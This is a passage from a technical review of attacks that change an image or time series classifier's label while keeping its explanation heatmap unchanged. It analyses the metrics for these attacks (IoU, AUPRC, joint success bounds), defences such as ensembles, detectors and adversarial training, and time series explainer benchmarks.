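The other heatmap score is intersection over union (IoU). The evaluator sets a threshold and counts pixels that score above it as highlighted. IoU is the number of pixels highlighted in both heatmaps divided by the number highlighted in at least one. It runs from 0 to 1.

The threshold matters a lot. Take the clean heatmap and heatmap P from the dog photograph in the previous section, with its six strips:

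| Threshold | Strips highlighted, clean | Strips highlighted, P | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.80 |
| 0.15 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.21 | 1, 2 | 1, 3, 4 | 0.25 |

RTS largely avoids this problem because its heatmaps are already close to yes-or-no maps.

Zhang and colleagues call an attacked heatmap plausible if its IoU with the clean one is above 0.5, a rule they took from object detection. When two heatmaps highlight equally large areas, an IoU of 0.5 means that two thirds of each area overlaps with the other. Nobody has shown that people stop noticing the difference at this threshold.

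On ResNet-50, the average IoU for MASK was 0.65 with ADV² and 0.21 with PGD, and for RTS it was 0.93 with ADV² and 0.29 with PGD. The average IoU with ADV² was above 0.5 for all four explainers on both classifiers.

IoU and pixel difference give different results for which explainer best resisted the attack. By IoU, GRAD heatmaps were the hardest to keep unchanged. By pixel difference on ResNet-50, they stayed closer to the originals than those of CAM or MASK. Even PGD, which does not take the heatmap into account, changed GRAD heatmaps by only 0.10, so a small difference here may be due more to what gradient heatmaps look like than to the attack.

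### How many images passed both tests?

The label ASR does not depend on the heatmap. Zhang and colleagues could have used the plausibility rule to count plausible heatmaps as well, but they report average IoU instead and don't give the share of images that met both conditions.

The averages limit the share s of heatmaps that score above 0.5. Those heatmaps can score at most 1 each and the others at most 0.5, so the average can't exceed s + 0.5(1 − s). An average of 0.65 therefore requires s to be at least 0.3. The average must also be more than 0.5s, even if all the other heatmaps score 0, so s is less than twice the average.

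| Explainer and attack | Average IoU | Possible share above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MASK, PGD | 0.21 | 0% to 42% |
| MASK, ADV² | 0.65 | 30% to 100% |
| RTS, PGD | 0.29 | 0% to 58% |
| RTS, ADV² | 0.93 | 86% to 100% |

If the averages cover all 1,000 images, the joint success rate of ADV² on RTS was at least 86%, well above anything PGD could have reached. This is strong evidence that the attack works on RTS. On MASK, 98% of the labels changed and the average IoU was 0.65, so the joint rate was somewhere between 28% and 98%, and the attack could have failed on most images. The true rate is probably towards the upper end, because the lower limit requires a very odd mixture of perfect and borderline heatmaps.

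Two later attacks also reported the rate of label changes separately from the IoU of the heatmaps. *Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023) looked for one fixed perturbation that would make the classifier assign every image of a chosen class, such as dogs, to another class without changing the heatmaps. It changed the label on an average of 74% of the images. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack that does not require access to the classifier's internals. It changed 99% to 100% of the labels with about 200 queries per image, but CAM was the only explainer tested.

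### Why both outputs can be steered at once

Zhang and colleagues suspect that an explainer captures only part of what the classifier does, a mismatch they call the prediction-interpretation gap. GRAD measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, while MASK measures how it changes when an area of the image is removed and ignores the network's internal activity. If so, an attacker only has to make the image look normal by the one measure the explainer uses.

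They tested this with target heatmaps unrelated to the image, each a rectangle or circle at a random place, paired with a random wrong class. At least 99% of the labels still changed for every explainer. The table shows how far the resulting heatmaps were from the clean heatmap and from the target.

| Explainer | Distance from the clean heatmap | Distance from the random target |
|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 0.16 | 0.10 |
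| CAM | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| MASK | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| RTS | 0.49 | 0.07 |

The attack produced heatmaps that matched the target shape almost exactly for CAM and RTS, but the GRAD heatmaps moved only part of the way toward it. In another test, the target was the heatmap of an unrelated photograph from a third class, and the attack still changed every label.

These results show that an attacker can control the label and the heatmap almost independently. The heatmaps could still be accurate, since the altered image might have led the classifier to rely on the random patch. This is a real possibility for MASK, which is supposed to highlight an area only if removing it lowers the class probability. One could test this by replacing the patch with noise and checking whether the classifier still predicts the wrong label.

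RTS has the clearest gap between classifier and explainer. Once trained, its masking network produces heatmaps without using the classifier. The attacker has to fool both networks with the same image, but nothing forces their outputs to agree. CAM computes its heatmap directly from the classifier's last layer, yet it was about as easy to steer as RTS, so a closer connection to the classifier isn't enough to protect an explainer.

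The second piece of evidence is that an attack on one explainer seldom carries over to another. The next table shows the average change that each attack (columns) caused in each explainer's heatmaps (rows) on ResNet-50.

| Heatmaps from | PGD | Attack on GRAD | Attack on CAM | Attack on MASK | Attack on RTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
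| MASK | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 |

The PGD column is the right comparison because PGD isn't designed to preserve any heatmap. Most of the transferred attacks preserved heatmaps about as poorly as PGD. The attack on CAM is a partial exception, since it also noticeably reduced the change in the MASK and RTS heatmaps. The attack on MASK changed the RTS heatmaps more than three times as much as PGD did.

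Zhang and colleagues conclude that transfer "seems low", which makes sense for these four explainers because they work in very different ways. Low transfer is less safe to assume for closely related explainers, since Noppel and Wressnegger report some transfer within a family.

### A bound for Integrated Gradients

GRAD resisted the attack best as measured by IoU. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the attacker uses the gradient to change the label, which makes it hard to keep the gradient looking unchanged. They prove a related result for Integrated Gradients in Proposition 1.

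Suppose there are two classes, and f(x) is the probability of the positive one. The clean image x is negative, and the attacker wants f(x′) to be high. Now compute Integrated Gradients for x′, with the clean image x as the baseline instead of the usual black image, and call the resulting scores dᵢ. These add up to the change in output from the baseline to the image, so

f(x′) − f(x) = Σ dᵢ ≤ Σ |dᵢ|

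The left side is the change in the prediction, which the paper calls the prediction loss, and the right side is its interpretation loss. To raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, an attacker has to accept scores dᵢ whose sizes add up to at least 0.8, so the two goals of ADV² conflict.

The weak point is the baseline. Users see heatmaps of x and x′, both computed with the black image b as the baseline. They don't see the scores dᵢ, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a proxy for the difference between the two heatmaps.

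The stand-in is not necessary. The scores in the two real heatmaps add up to f(x) − f(b) and f(x′) − f(b), respectively. Subtracting the first heatmap from the second cancels f(b), so the differences between the real heatmaps also add up to f(x′) − f(x), and their absolute values add up to at least |f(x′) − f(x)|. This works as long as both heatmaps explain the positive class.

Even then, the bound guarantees very little. A probability can't change by more than 1, and a total heatmap change of 1, spread evenly over the image's 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, is 0.00002 per pixel. ADV² left changes of 0.01 to 0.09 per pixel in the four tested explainers, at least 500 times as large, and Zhang and colleagues considered those heatmaps highly similar to the originals. They acknowledge that the constraint may be loose enough for the attack to succeed anyway, and that an attacker could use methods that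 rely less on gradients.

### Which class does the heatmap explain?

In *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020), a direct reply to ADV², Boopathy, Liu and colleagues argue that hiding an attack from an explainer looks easy only because people compare heatmaps for a single class. A label attack lowers the score of the true class and raises the score of the wrong one, so they average the heatmap change over both classes.

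Let y be the true class, y′ the wrong one, and f_y(x) the raw score of class y. The explainer must produce scores that add up to the class score, as CAM and Integrated Gradients do. The total change in the heatmap for y′ is then at least f_y′(x′) − f_y′(x), and the total change in the heatmap for y is at least f_y(x) − f_y(x′). Add the two and rearrange:

2D ≥ [f_y(x) − f_y′(x)] + [f_y′(x′) − f_y(x′)]

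D is the average change over the two classes. If the attack succeeded, y′ now has the higher score, so the second bracket can't be negative. D is therefore at least half of the classifier's original margin, the lead of the true class over the wrong one. A bigger budget doesn't lower this limit.

The bound is fairly tight. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the median bound was 3.54 and the median heatmap change was 4.36. Boopathy and colleagues also built attacks that tried to minimize the heatmap change. When they raised the attack budget by 60%, the CAM change for one class shifted by about 9%, but the two-class change by only 3%. In one example, where the predicted label changed from monkey to fish, the attack that preserved the monkey heatmap disturbed the fish heatmap more than PGD did.

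The two papers compare different pairs of heatmaps, so this doesn't refute ADV². Zhang and colleagues define a heatmap as an explanation of the label the classifier gives, so they compare the monkey heatmap of the clean image with the fish heatmap of the attacked one. These are also the heatmaps a user would see. Boopathy and colleagues compare the clean and attacked images' heatmaps for the same label, first monkey and then fish.

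An image of two pixels shows how much this matters:

| | Monkey heatmap | Monkey score | Fish heatmap | Fish score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (3, 1) | 4 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Attacked image | (1, 0) | 1 | (3, 1) | 4 |

The margin is 3, so the average change must be at least 1.5. It is 3, because each heatmap changes by 2 in the first pixel and 1 in the second. The user sees (3, 1) both before and after the attack, so the displayed heatmap does not reveal the attack, but the two-class measure clearly does.

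A hospital could show the heatmaps of the two leading classes instead of one. That would give a doctor more information, but nobody could compute D from it, because D requires the clean image and the hospital has only the attacked one. The two-class measure is more useful to someone testing or training a classifier, who has both images.

### Using several explainers

Since attacks transfer poorly, Zhang and colleagues suggest running several explainers of different kinds, but they leave two problems to future work. Explainers often disagree on ordinary images, so it is hard to know which disagreements indicate an attack. An attacker who knows about the defence can also add a heatmap term for every explainer to the objective.

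A set of explainers can be used in two ways, which have opposite effects on ADV². One is to average their heatmaps. *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020) tested this on a VGG-16 network with four explainers. An attack on one explainer did not transfer well to the others, and the average preserved the original explanation best. Averaging helped even when the attacker knew which explainers were included. Baniecki and Biecek use this result to illustrate the defence in their survey.

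But those attacks tried to change the heatmap without changing the label. ADV² tries to preserve the heatmap, and averaging helps it do so. In the transfer table above, the attack on CAM changed the four heatmaps by an average of 0.11, compared with 0.21 for PGD. The average heatmap can't change by more than the average of the four changes, so a person would see a wrong label beside a heatmap that has changed less than it may under PGD. Averaging also discards the disagreement between the heatmaps, which is the useful information against an attack that preserves explanations.

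The other way is to look in the separate heatmaps for that disagreement or other signs of an attack. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety*, trained one small detector on the heatmaps of each of four explainers and a fifth on the images themselves. A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote, combined the five outputs. The combined detector's score is the chance that it rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the score was 0.98 or higher against attackers who knew the classifier but not the detector, and fell as low as 0.79 against attackers who had to design their images on a substitute classifier.

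Wang and colleagues reason that an ordinary attack limits the change to the image but not to the gradients, so their detector can use the gradients to identify the attack. They didn't test the detector against ADV², which was designed to remove this clue. Their four explainers all use gradients or something close to them, so the set is less varied than the one Zhang and colleagues had in mind.

Wang and colleagues tested attackers who aimed at one of the five small detectors. Between 26% and 45% of the resulting images escaped the combined detector. Only about one in ten of those also fooled the classifier, so the joint success rate was roughly 3% to 5%. This is encouraging, and the ADV² results lack this kind of figure. However, nobody attacked the whole ensemble directly, because Wang and colleagues knew of no method for attacking a random forest. A low joint rate for attacks on one component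 is weak evidence of how well an attack that pursues both goals from the start would do.

Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) address the first problem, disagreement between explainers on ordinary images, in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*. They combined ten explainers and tested whether the result identified the patches that mattered most to the classifier. They covered the top 20 patches and measured how well the classifier still did, so a lower score means a better explanation. On ImageNet, the best single explainer scored 0.34 and a simple average of all ten scored 0.37, so combining explainers without checking them first can make the explanation worse.

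Results improved when Xu and colleagues kept only explainers whose errors seemed to follow a known statistical pattern, in which large errors are much rarer than small ones. The best combination then scored 0.30. They tested the combinations with random noise, not an adversary. An attacker has no reason to produce errors that follow the pattern, so it is unclear whether this selection would help or hurt under ADV².

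### Training the explainer on attacks

The second defence is to train the explainer on ADV² images. Zhang and colleagues tried this on RTS by adding a term to the training objective that rewards a large difference between the heatmaps of a clean image and its attacked version. The other three explainers have no weights of their own to train.

The retrained explainer was much more sensitive to random noise that led the classifier to a wrong label. ADV² could no longer produce heatmaps that resembled the clean ones, while retraining hardly changed the heatmaps for clean images. Most of the evidence is a handful of example images, plus a brief note that the pixel distances are consistent with them. Zhang and colleagues say only that the training "potentially helps".

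Another problem is that the extra term rewards a heatmap for changing under attack, whether or not the new heatmap shows what misled the classifier. An explainer could do well by recognising attacked images and highlighting something arbitrary, which would help detect attacks but not explain the predictions. Such an explainer might also be more vulnerable to a prediction-preserving attacker, which is one side of the defender's dilemma that Noppel and Wressnegger describe.

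Other defences train the classifier instead. Boopathy and colleagues penalised changes in the heatmaps during training, and their results support the two-class measure. Under a PGD attack on CIFAR-10, a classifier trained with a form of that measure classified 27% of the images correctly, compared with 6.5% for the one-class version. But such specialised training may be unnecessary. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* that ordinary adversarial training on label attacks defended a relative of CAM better than the specialised methods did. Every method they tested lowered accuracy on clean images by between 5 and 22 percentage points.

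## How time series explainers are scored without an adversary

A heatmap of a brainwave recording is much harder to judge than one of a dog photograph, because anyone can see whether the heatmap covers the dog but few people know what the right part of a brainwave looks like. Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues add in *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency* that the change from one time step to the next is often negligible, so patterns appear only over longer stretches.

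Many series have several channels. PAM, a dataset of people's movements, has 17 sensor channels and 600 time steps per sample, so an attribution consists of 10,200 scores, one for each sensor at each time step. An explainer can identify the right time step but the wrong sensor, or the reverse.

An attack on such a grid is hard to interpret without knowing how good the grid was before the attack. The correct regions of real recordings are rarely known, so researchers mostly plant a signal in artificial data and check whether explainers find it.

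### Planted signals

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, generated random background series, each a grid of 50 channels by 50 time steps. They then added 1 to every cell in a chosen box for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. Only the box distinguishes the classes, so it is the correct mask. They combined ten layouts with seven kinds of background to get 70 datasets. In some layouts the box moves from sample to sample or covers less than 5% of the grid, and in two the classes differ in the position of the signal instead of its value.

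A planted box shows where the information is, but a classifier may need only part of that information. Ismail and colleagues therefore also hid the cells that each explainer scored highest and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell. They drew the replacement values from the process that generated the data, so that accuracy would not fall merely because the input was unusual.

Ismail and colleagues tested ten explainers on four types of neural network, using only classifiers with over 95% accuracy. The type of network affected the results more than the explainer did. Explainers tended to find the right time steps but then highlight nearly every channel at those steps. The heatmaps were much better when they gave the same grid of time steps and channels to an image network, or rearranged it into a single channel. The problem therefore seems to come from having to separate time from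 channels.

The proposed remedy scores each time step by how much the heatmap changes when that step is hidden, scores each channel at the important steps the same way, and multiplies the two scores. On one layout, this raised the plain gradient's combined precision and recall score from 0.33 to 0.40, which is still low.

In the same study, the explainers whose highlighted regions caused the steepest loss of accuracy when hidden usually had the lowest precision and recall. A large loss in any test that hides highlighted regions is therefore weak evidence that an explainer found the planted signal.

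### Six datasets, four with answers

Queen and colleagues built new datasets to test TimeX, the explainer they presented in 2023. TimeX trains one network to produce masks and a copy of the classifier to work on the masked series. The copy must match the original classifier's outputs and internally treat the same inputs as similar. TimeX uses a copy because the original classifier was not trained on masked series.

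In *TimeX++*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) object that the copy can learn to read the label from the mask itself. Suppose every reading is +1 or −1, and the label depends only on reading 50. A bad explainer could reveal any +1 for one class and any −1 for the other, and the copy would predict perfectly from masks that have nothing to do with reading 50. TimeX++ is instead trained to generate a new series from the mask and the input that resembles real data, and it checks whether the original classifier gives the same output for that series.

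Both papers use the six datasets below, among others. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* reuses these six and the scores described in the next part.

| Dataset | Time steps × channels | What the classifier must recognise | Correct mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqComb-UV | 200 × 1 | Combination of rising and falling stretches | Both stretches |
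| SeqComb-MV | 200 × 4 | The same, on random channels | Both stretches, on their own channels |
| LowVar | 200 × 2 | Level and channel of a quiet stretch | The quiet stretch |
| ECG | 360 × 1 | Type of heartbeat | The QRS interval |
| PAM | 600 × 17 | One of eight activities | None |
| Epilepsy | 178 × 1 | Seizure or no seizure | None |

The three artificial datasets start from a noisy background. For SeqComb-UV, Queen and colleagues insert two separate stretches of 10 to 20 steps, each with a rising or falling trend. Two rising stretches make class 1, two falling ones make class 2, and one of each makes class 3. Class 0 has no inserted stretches. The mask covers 10% to 20% of the series. For SeqComb-MV, they insert the stretches on randomly chosen channels, and the mask covers 2.5% to 5% of the grid.

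LowVar replaces a random stretch of the background with noise that barely varies. The noise is centered on −1.5 or 1.5 in one of two channels, which gives four classes. Queen and colleagues consider this a harder test because the signal doesn't stand out as an anomaly. An explainer that only highlights sharp changes would miss most of the signal.

Even these masks may not show exactly what a classifier used. For example, a classifier could recognise class 1 in SeqComb-UV by finding one rising stretch and no falling one. An explainer that correctly reported this would score lower for leaving out the second rising stretch.

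The ECG dataset consists of one-second windows cut from recordings of 47 people. Queen and colleagues kept normal beats and two abnormal types, left and right bundle branch block, in which the electrical signal is delayed or blocked on one side of the heart. Cardiologists diagnose both from the QRS interval, the spike at readings 80 to 100 in the earlier heartbeat example. Software marks this interval in each recording. The test includes only abnormal beats, because a normal label means nothing is wrong, which is hard to tie to one place in the recording.

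The mask marks what a doctor would look at, so a faithful heatmap scores badly if the classifier has learned to use something else.

PAM labels each six-second window with an activity, such as walking, that lasts the whole window, and Epilepsy labels each one-second brainwave recording by whether it comes from a seizure. Neither dataset records which part of the input justifies the label, so Queen and colleagues hide the cells with the lowest scores and check whether the classifier still works on the rest.

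Liu and colleagues also do the reverse, hiding the top 10%, and their results depend heavily on what replaces the hidden values. On Epilepsy, hiding a random 10% leaves the classifier's score at 0.94. Hiding the cells that TimeX ranks highest lowers the score to 0.85 when they are replaced with the average value and to 0.45 when they are replaced with zero. *XTSC-Bench* (2023), an earlier benchmark, questions such replacements because a zero in a time series may itself be an informative anomaly.

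### Precision and recall at every threshold

Where a correct mask exists, an evaluator can apply a threshold τ to the heatmap, as for intersection over union, and compare the highlighted steps with the mask. Precision is the share of highlighted steps that are correct, and recall is the share of correct steps that are highlighted. Here are two invented heatmaps for a series of ten steps, in which steps 4 to 6 are correct:

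| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharp heatmap | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diffuse heatmap | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

| Threshold | Sharp: precision | Sharp: recall | Diffuse: precision | Diffuse: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
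| 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 67% | 100% | 67% |

The diffuse heatmap has the same recall as the sharp one at every threshold, because the two agree on steps 4 to 6. It loses precision at the lower thresholds, where it highlights steps unrelated to the label.

To avoid depending on one threshold, Queen and colleagues average over all of them. If P(τ) and R(τ) are the precision and recall at threshold τ, then

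AUP = ∫₀¹ P(τ) dτ and AUR = ∫₀¹ R(τ) dτ

Time series explainers can be scored by the area under the precision curve, the area under the recall curve, and the area under the curve that plots precision against recall (AUPRC).

| | AUPRC | AUP | AUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp heatmap | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Diffuse heatmap | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

AUR is the average score of the correct steps, here (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3 = 0.8. This is because a correct step with a score of 0.6 counts as found at every threshold up to 0.6, so it contributes 0.6 to the total. An explainer that gave every step a score of 1 would therefore get a perfect AUR.

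AUR also depends on the scale of the scores. Halving every score in the sharp heatmap would halve its AUR to 0.4, though the heatmap would look the same on a rescaled colour bar. AUPRC would stay at 1.00 because it depends only on the ranking. A random ranking gets an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of correct cells, which is about 0.15 on SeqComb-UV and 0.04 on SeqComb-MV, so the same AUPRC is further above chance on SeqComb-MV.

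Ismail and colleagues use the names AUP and AUR for different quantities, so numbers from the two benchmarks are not comparable. They weight each cell by its score, so missing a cell with a score near zero barely lowers recall. If an explainer gave step 4 a score of 1 and everything else 0, ordinary recall would be 33%, but their weighted recall would be 100%.

The next table shows some published results. Dynamask, a time series explainer, searches for a mask separately for each input.

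| Dataset | Explainer | AUPRC | AUP | AUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqComb-UV | Dynamask | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| SeqComb-UV | Integrated Gradients | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| SeqComb-UV | TimeX | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| SeqComb-UV | TimeX++ | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| ECG | Dynamask | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| ECG | Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| ECG | TimeX | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| ECG | TimeX++ | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.46 |

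On SeqComb-UV, Dynamask highlights mostly correct steps, but it gives the correct steps an average score of only 0.10. Queen and colleagues regard AUR as less critical than AUP on the artificial datasets because the planted signals are redundant and a few points are enough to recognise them. This is reasonable for a rising trend, but a cardiologist needs the whole interval to see how wide a spike is.

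The newer explainers' lead also varies by dataset. On SeqComb-MV, TimeX has an AUPRC of 0.69 and Integrated Gradients has 0.33, but both score 0.87 on LowVar. Even on clean ECG recordings, TimeX's heatmaps are far from the correct mask.

### AMEE: ranking explainers without a mask

Most real datasets have no mask, but users such as hospitals still have to choose an explainer. *Robust Explainer Recommendation for Time Series Classification* (Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2023) proposes a method for this choice called AMEE. AMEE trains several classifiers, called referees, on the same data. It then replaces the time steps that an explainer ranks highest, starting with the top few percent and continuing until the whole series is replaced, and records the referees' accuracy at each stage. A faster drop in accuracy means the highlighted steps were more informative.

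Suppose a referee classifies 100% of series correctly when nothing is hidden and 50% when everything is. With half of each series hidden, its accuracy is 50% if explainer A chose the time steps to hide, 80% if they were chosen at random, and 90% if explainer B chose them. The areas under the three accuracy curves are 0.625, 0.775 and 0.825. AMEE rescales these areas so that the best explainer, which has the smallest area, gets an "explanation power" of 1 and the worst gets 0. A gets 1, the random choice gets 0.25 and B gets 0.

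The score is purely relative. If Nguyen and colleagues dropped B from the comparison, the random choice's score would fall from 0.25 to 0, even though the random choice itself had not changed.

The evaluation uses up to five referees of different types and replaces values in four ways, with either the average or random noise, each computed for that time step or for the whole dataset. It covered eight explainers, plus a random heatmap, on ten artificial datasets and 15 real ones. The artificial datasets are single channels from the benchmark of Ismail and colleagues, so the correct mask could be scored as a ninth explainer. It ranked first on nine of the ten.

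Nguyen and colleagues report that explanation power agrees closely with F1, a score that combines precision and recall against the correct mask. Their published figures show stronger agreement on easy data, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.95 on one of the easiest datasets but only 0.50 on a hard one. Part of the gap may arise because F1 uses a fixed threshold of 0.5, which lowers the scores of heatmaps with a few high peaks.

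On the 15 real datasets, SHAP applied to a classifier called ROCKET did best, with an average explanation power of 0.84 and first place on seven datasets. The random heatmap beat at least one real explainer on 12 datasets, which is a good reason to include a random heatmap in any such comparison, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend.

#### What "robust" means here

In the title of the AMEE paper, "robust" describes the ranking of explainers, which Nguyen and colleagues want to be independent of any one referee or kind of replacement. On their hardest artificial dataset, a single kind of replacement could put the correct mask in sixth place, while using all four kinds together put it first. On recordings of people jumping, one referee with 92% accuracy ranked the random heatmap best. The full set of referees gave higher ranks to explainers that agreed with the sports experts who had recorded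 the data.

None of this measures resistance to an attacker, so an explainer could have an explanation power of 1 and still be very easy to manipulate. AMEE computes each heatmap once, on the clean series, and uses it to decide where the replacements go. It never runs the explainer on the altered series, so it can't detect whether the heatmap would change. The replacements can be as large as the signal itself, whereas an attacker has to keep the changes small. A loss of accuracy also counts in the explainer's favour, which is the opposite of what it means in an attack.

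AMEE also does not test whether a heatmap is faithful to the classifier it explains, because the referees are usually other classifiers. If a hospital's classifier relies on a recording artefact that the referees ignore, hiding the artefact does not lower their accuracy, so a heatmap that correctly highlights it gets a low score.

*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) raises the further problem that the classifier's biases may influence the results of such tests. For example, a classifier might label any flat series "normal". Flattening any part of an abnormal heartbeat could then change its label to "normal", while flattening part of a normal heartbeat would never change its label. The average loss of accuracy would partly reflect this bias instead of the quality of the heatmaps.

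### Stability scores

Some benchmarks run the explainer again on a changed input. XTSC-Bench measures the largest and the average change in the heatmap over all inputs within a small distance of the original, assuming that the classifier's output stays roughly the same. A prediction-preserving attack searches for the largest change, but an evaluator who estimates it by trying random inputs within that distance finds only the largest heatmap change among those tried, which may be far below the true maximum.

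*On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2023) moves the real data to channels that previously held noise, trains new classifiers, and compares the saliency rankings of the same cells before and after the move. On one dataset, the Integrated Gradients rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.81 for a recurrent network and 0.12 for a transformer. Because the classifiers were retrained, the transformer's low correlation may mean that the new model learned to use different cells.

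Stability tests from the past year also vary in what they change:

- *A Self-explainable Model of Long Time Series* (2025) adds random noise to Epilepsy recordings and measures how much the explanation of each segment changes.
- *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) leaves the input alone and changes the background set, the examples that SHAP uses to fill in hidden values. It repeats this ten times for one series per dataset.
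- *TimeSAE* (2026) tests explainers, including TimeX and TimeX++, on data from a different source than their training data.
- *CoLaX* (2026), from November, adds noise, shifts the series by one to five steps, or rescales it by up to 20%, and keeps only the changed series that still get the same label.

CoLaX's heatmaps barely changed. The average Spearman correlation with the original heatmap was 0.99 under both noise and rescaling, and 0.96 under shifts. The overlap of the highest-scoring steps was lower under shifts, at 0.72, but this isn't necessarily a flaw. If a heartbeat starts three steps later, a good heatmap should move three steps too, and a score that compares the heatmaps step by step penalises that movement. Braganca's doctoral thesis on evaluating time series explanations includes dynamic time warping among its distance measures. This method stretches and compresses two curves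 to align them before comparing them, so it penalises shifts less.

Stability scores have also begun to influence which explanation a user sees. XMA, the method in *Unified Time Series Explanations via Amortized Optimization and Instance-level Multi-Expert Knowledge Distillation*, runs several explainers on each training input and picks the heatmap with the best combined score for faithfulness and robustness. It then trains a network to produce such heatmaps directly.

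High stability under random noise is weak evidence of stability under attack, because random changes mostly cancel out. Suppose one score in a heatmap depends on 200 readings, and a change of ε in any of them moves the score by ε, up or down. An attacker who changes every reading by ε in the right direction moves the score by 200ε. If the direction of each change is random, the score typically moves by √200 × ε, or about 14ε, which is roughly a fourteenth as far.

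## What the time series attack scores show and what they leave out

TSEF, the attack in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, searches for a change to a time series that makes the classifier output a wrong label chosen by the attacker while keeping the heatmap on the evidence for the original label. The paper's main text defines success as meeting both conditions, but its appendix counts any attack that produces the target label. The results tables use the appendix's definition and report the attack success rate (ASR) for labels separately from the heatmap's average AUPRC, AUP and AUR. They don't give the share of series that met both conditions, and the paper sets no threshold for counting a heatmap as preserved.

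These are the scores on LowVar, the dataset with a low-variance stretch planted in one of two channels. The explainer is TimeX++, and AUPRC measures how well its heatmaps match the correct mask after the attack.

| Attack on LowVar | Label ASR | Average AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| TSEF | 0.848 | 0.845 |
| ADV², adapted to time series | 0.795 | 0.617 |
| PGD | 0.846 | 0.258 |
| Random noise | 0.014 | 0.786 |

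### Bounds on the joint success rate

The two averages limit what the joint rate can be, much as the average IoU did for ADV². Let m be the average match, on a scale from 0 to 1, t the score at which a heatmap counts as preserved, and q the share of preserved heatmaps. The earlier argument, with t in place of 0.5, says that m is at least qt and at most q + (1 − q)t, so

(m − t)/(1 − t) ≤ q ≤ m/t

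The joint rate can't be higher than the smaller of ASR and q. If ASR and q add up to more than 1, some series must meet both conditions, and the joint rate is at least ASR + q − 1.

For 100 LowVar series, if a heatmap counts as preserved when it scores at least 0.5, TSEF's average of 0.845 requires at least 69 preserved heatmaps. The minimum occurs when 69 heatmaps score 1 and the other 31 score just under 0.5. TSEF missed the target label on about 15 series. If all of those are among the 69, about 54 series have both a preserved heatmap and the target label. If every heatmap is preserved, the joint rate equals the ASR, 85%. PGD's average of 0.258 allows at most 51 preserved heatmaps.

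Here are the bounds for three datasets, all with TimeX++ and a threshold of 0.5:

| Attack | LowVar | PAM | Epilepsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSEF | 54% to 85% | 37% to 61% | 2% to 20% |
| ADV² | 3% to 80% | 23% to 59% | 0% to 19% |
| PGD | 0% to 52% | 0% to 60% | 0% to 19% |

The paper's claim that one attack can meet both conditions still holds after this check. Under TSEF, more than half of the LowVar series got both a wrong label and a heatmap that matches the mask fairly well, so such attacks clearly exist.

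The rankings are much less certain. On LowVar, TSEF beat PGD, since TSEF's minimum of 54% is above PGD's maximum of 52%. The averages don't show whether TSEF beat ADV² or whether ADV² beat PGD on that dataset, though TSEF probably beat ADV², since the opposite would require an odd distribution of scores. On PAM and Epilepsy, the averages don't rank any of the three.

Even TSEF's lead over PGD is guaranteed only for thresholds between about 0.46 and 0.66. At 0.8, TSEF's joint rate could be anywhere from 7% to 85%, and PGD's from 0% to 32%. With TimeX or Integrated Gradients as the explainer, the lead is also not guaranteed at a threshold of 0.5.

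The uncertainty remains even when the ASR is nearly perfect. The paper also reports results for a classifier built on TimesFM 2.5, a large pretrained time series model. TSEF changed more than 99.9% of that classifier's LowVar labels, with an average match of 0.795. The joint rate is therefore almost equal to the share of heatmaps that were preserved, but that share could be anywhere from 59% to 100%.

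#### Which series the averages cover

The paper doesn't state whether the match averages cover all attacked series or only those that reached the target label. The margins of error suggest that they cover all of them. Random noise reached the target on 1.4% of the series, compared with 85% for PGD. If the averages covered only those series, the noise average would include about a sixtieth as many series as the PGD average, and its margin of error should be roughly eight times as wide. But the margins are almost the same, ±0.004 for noise and ±0.005 for PGD.

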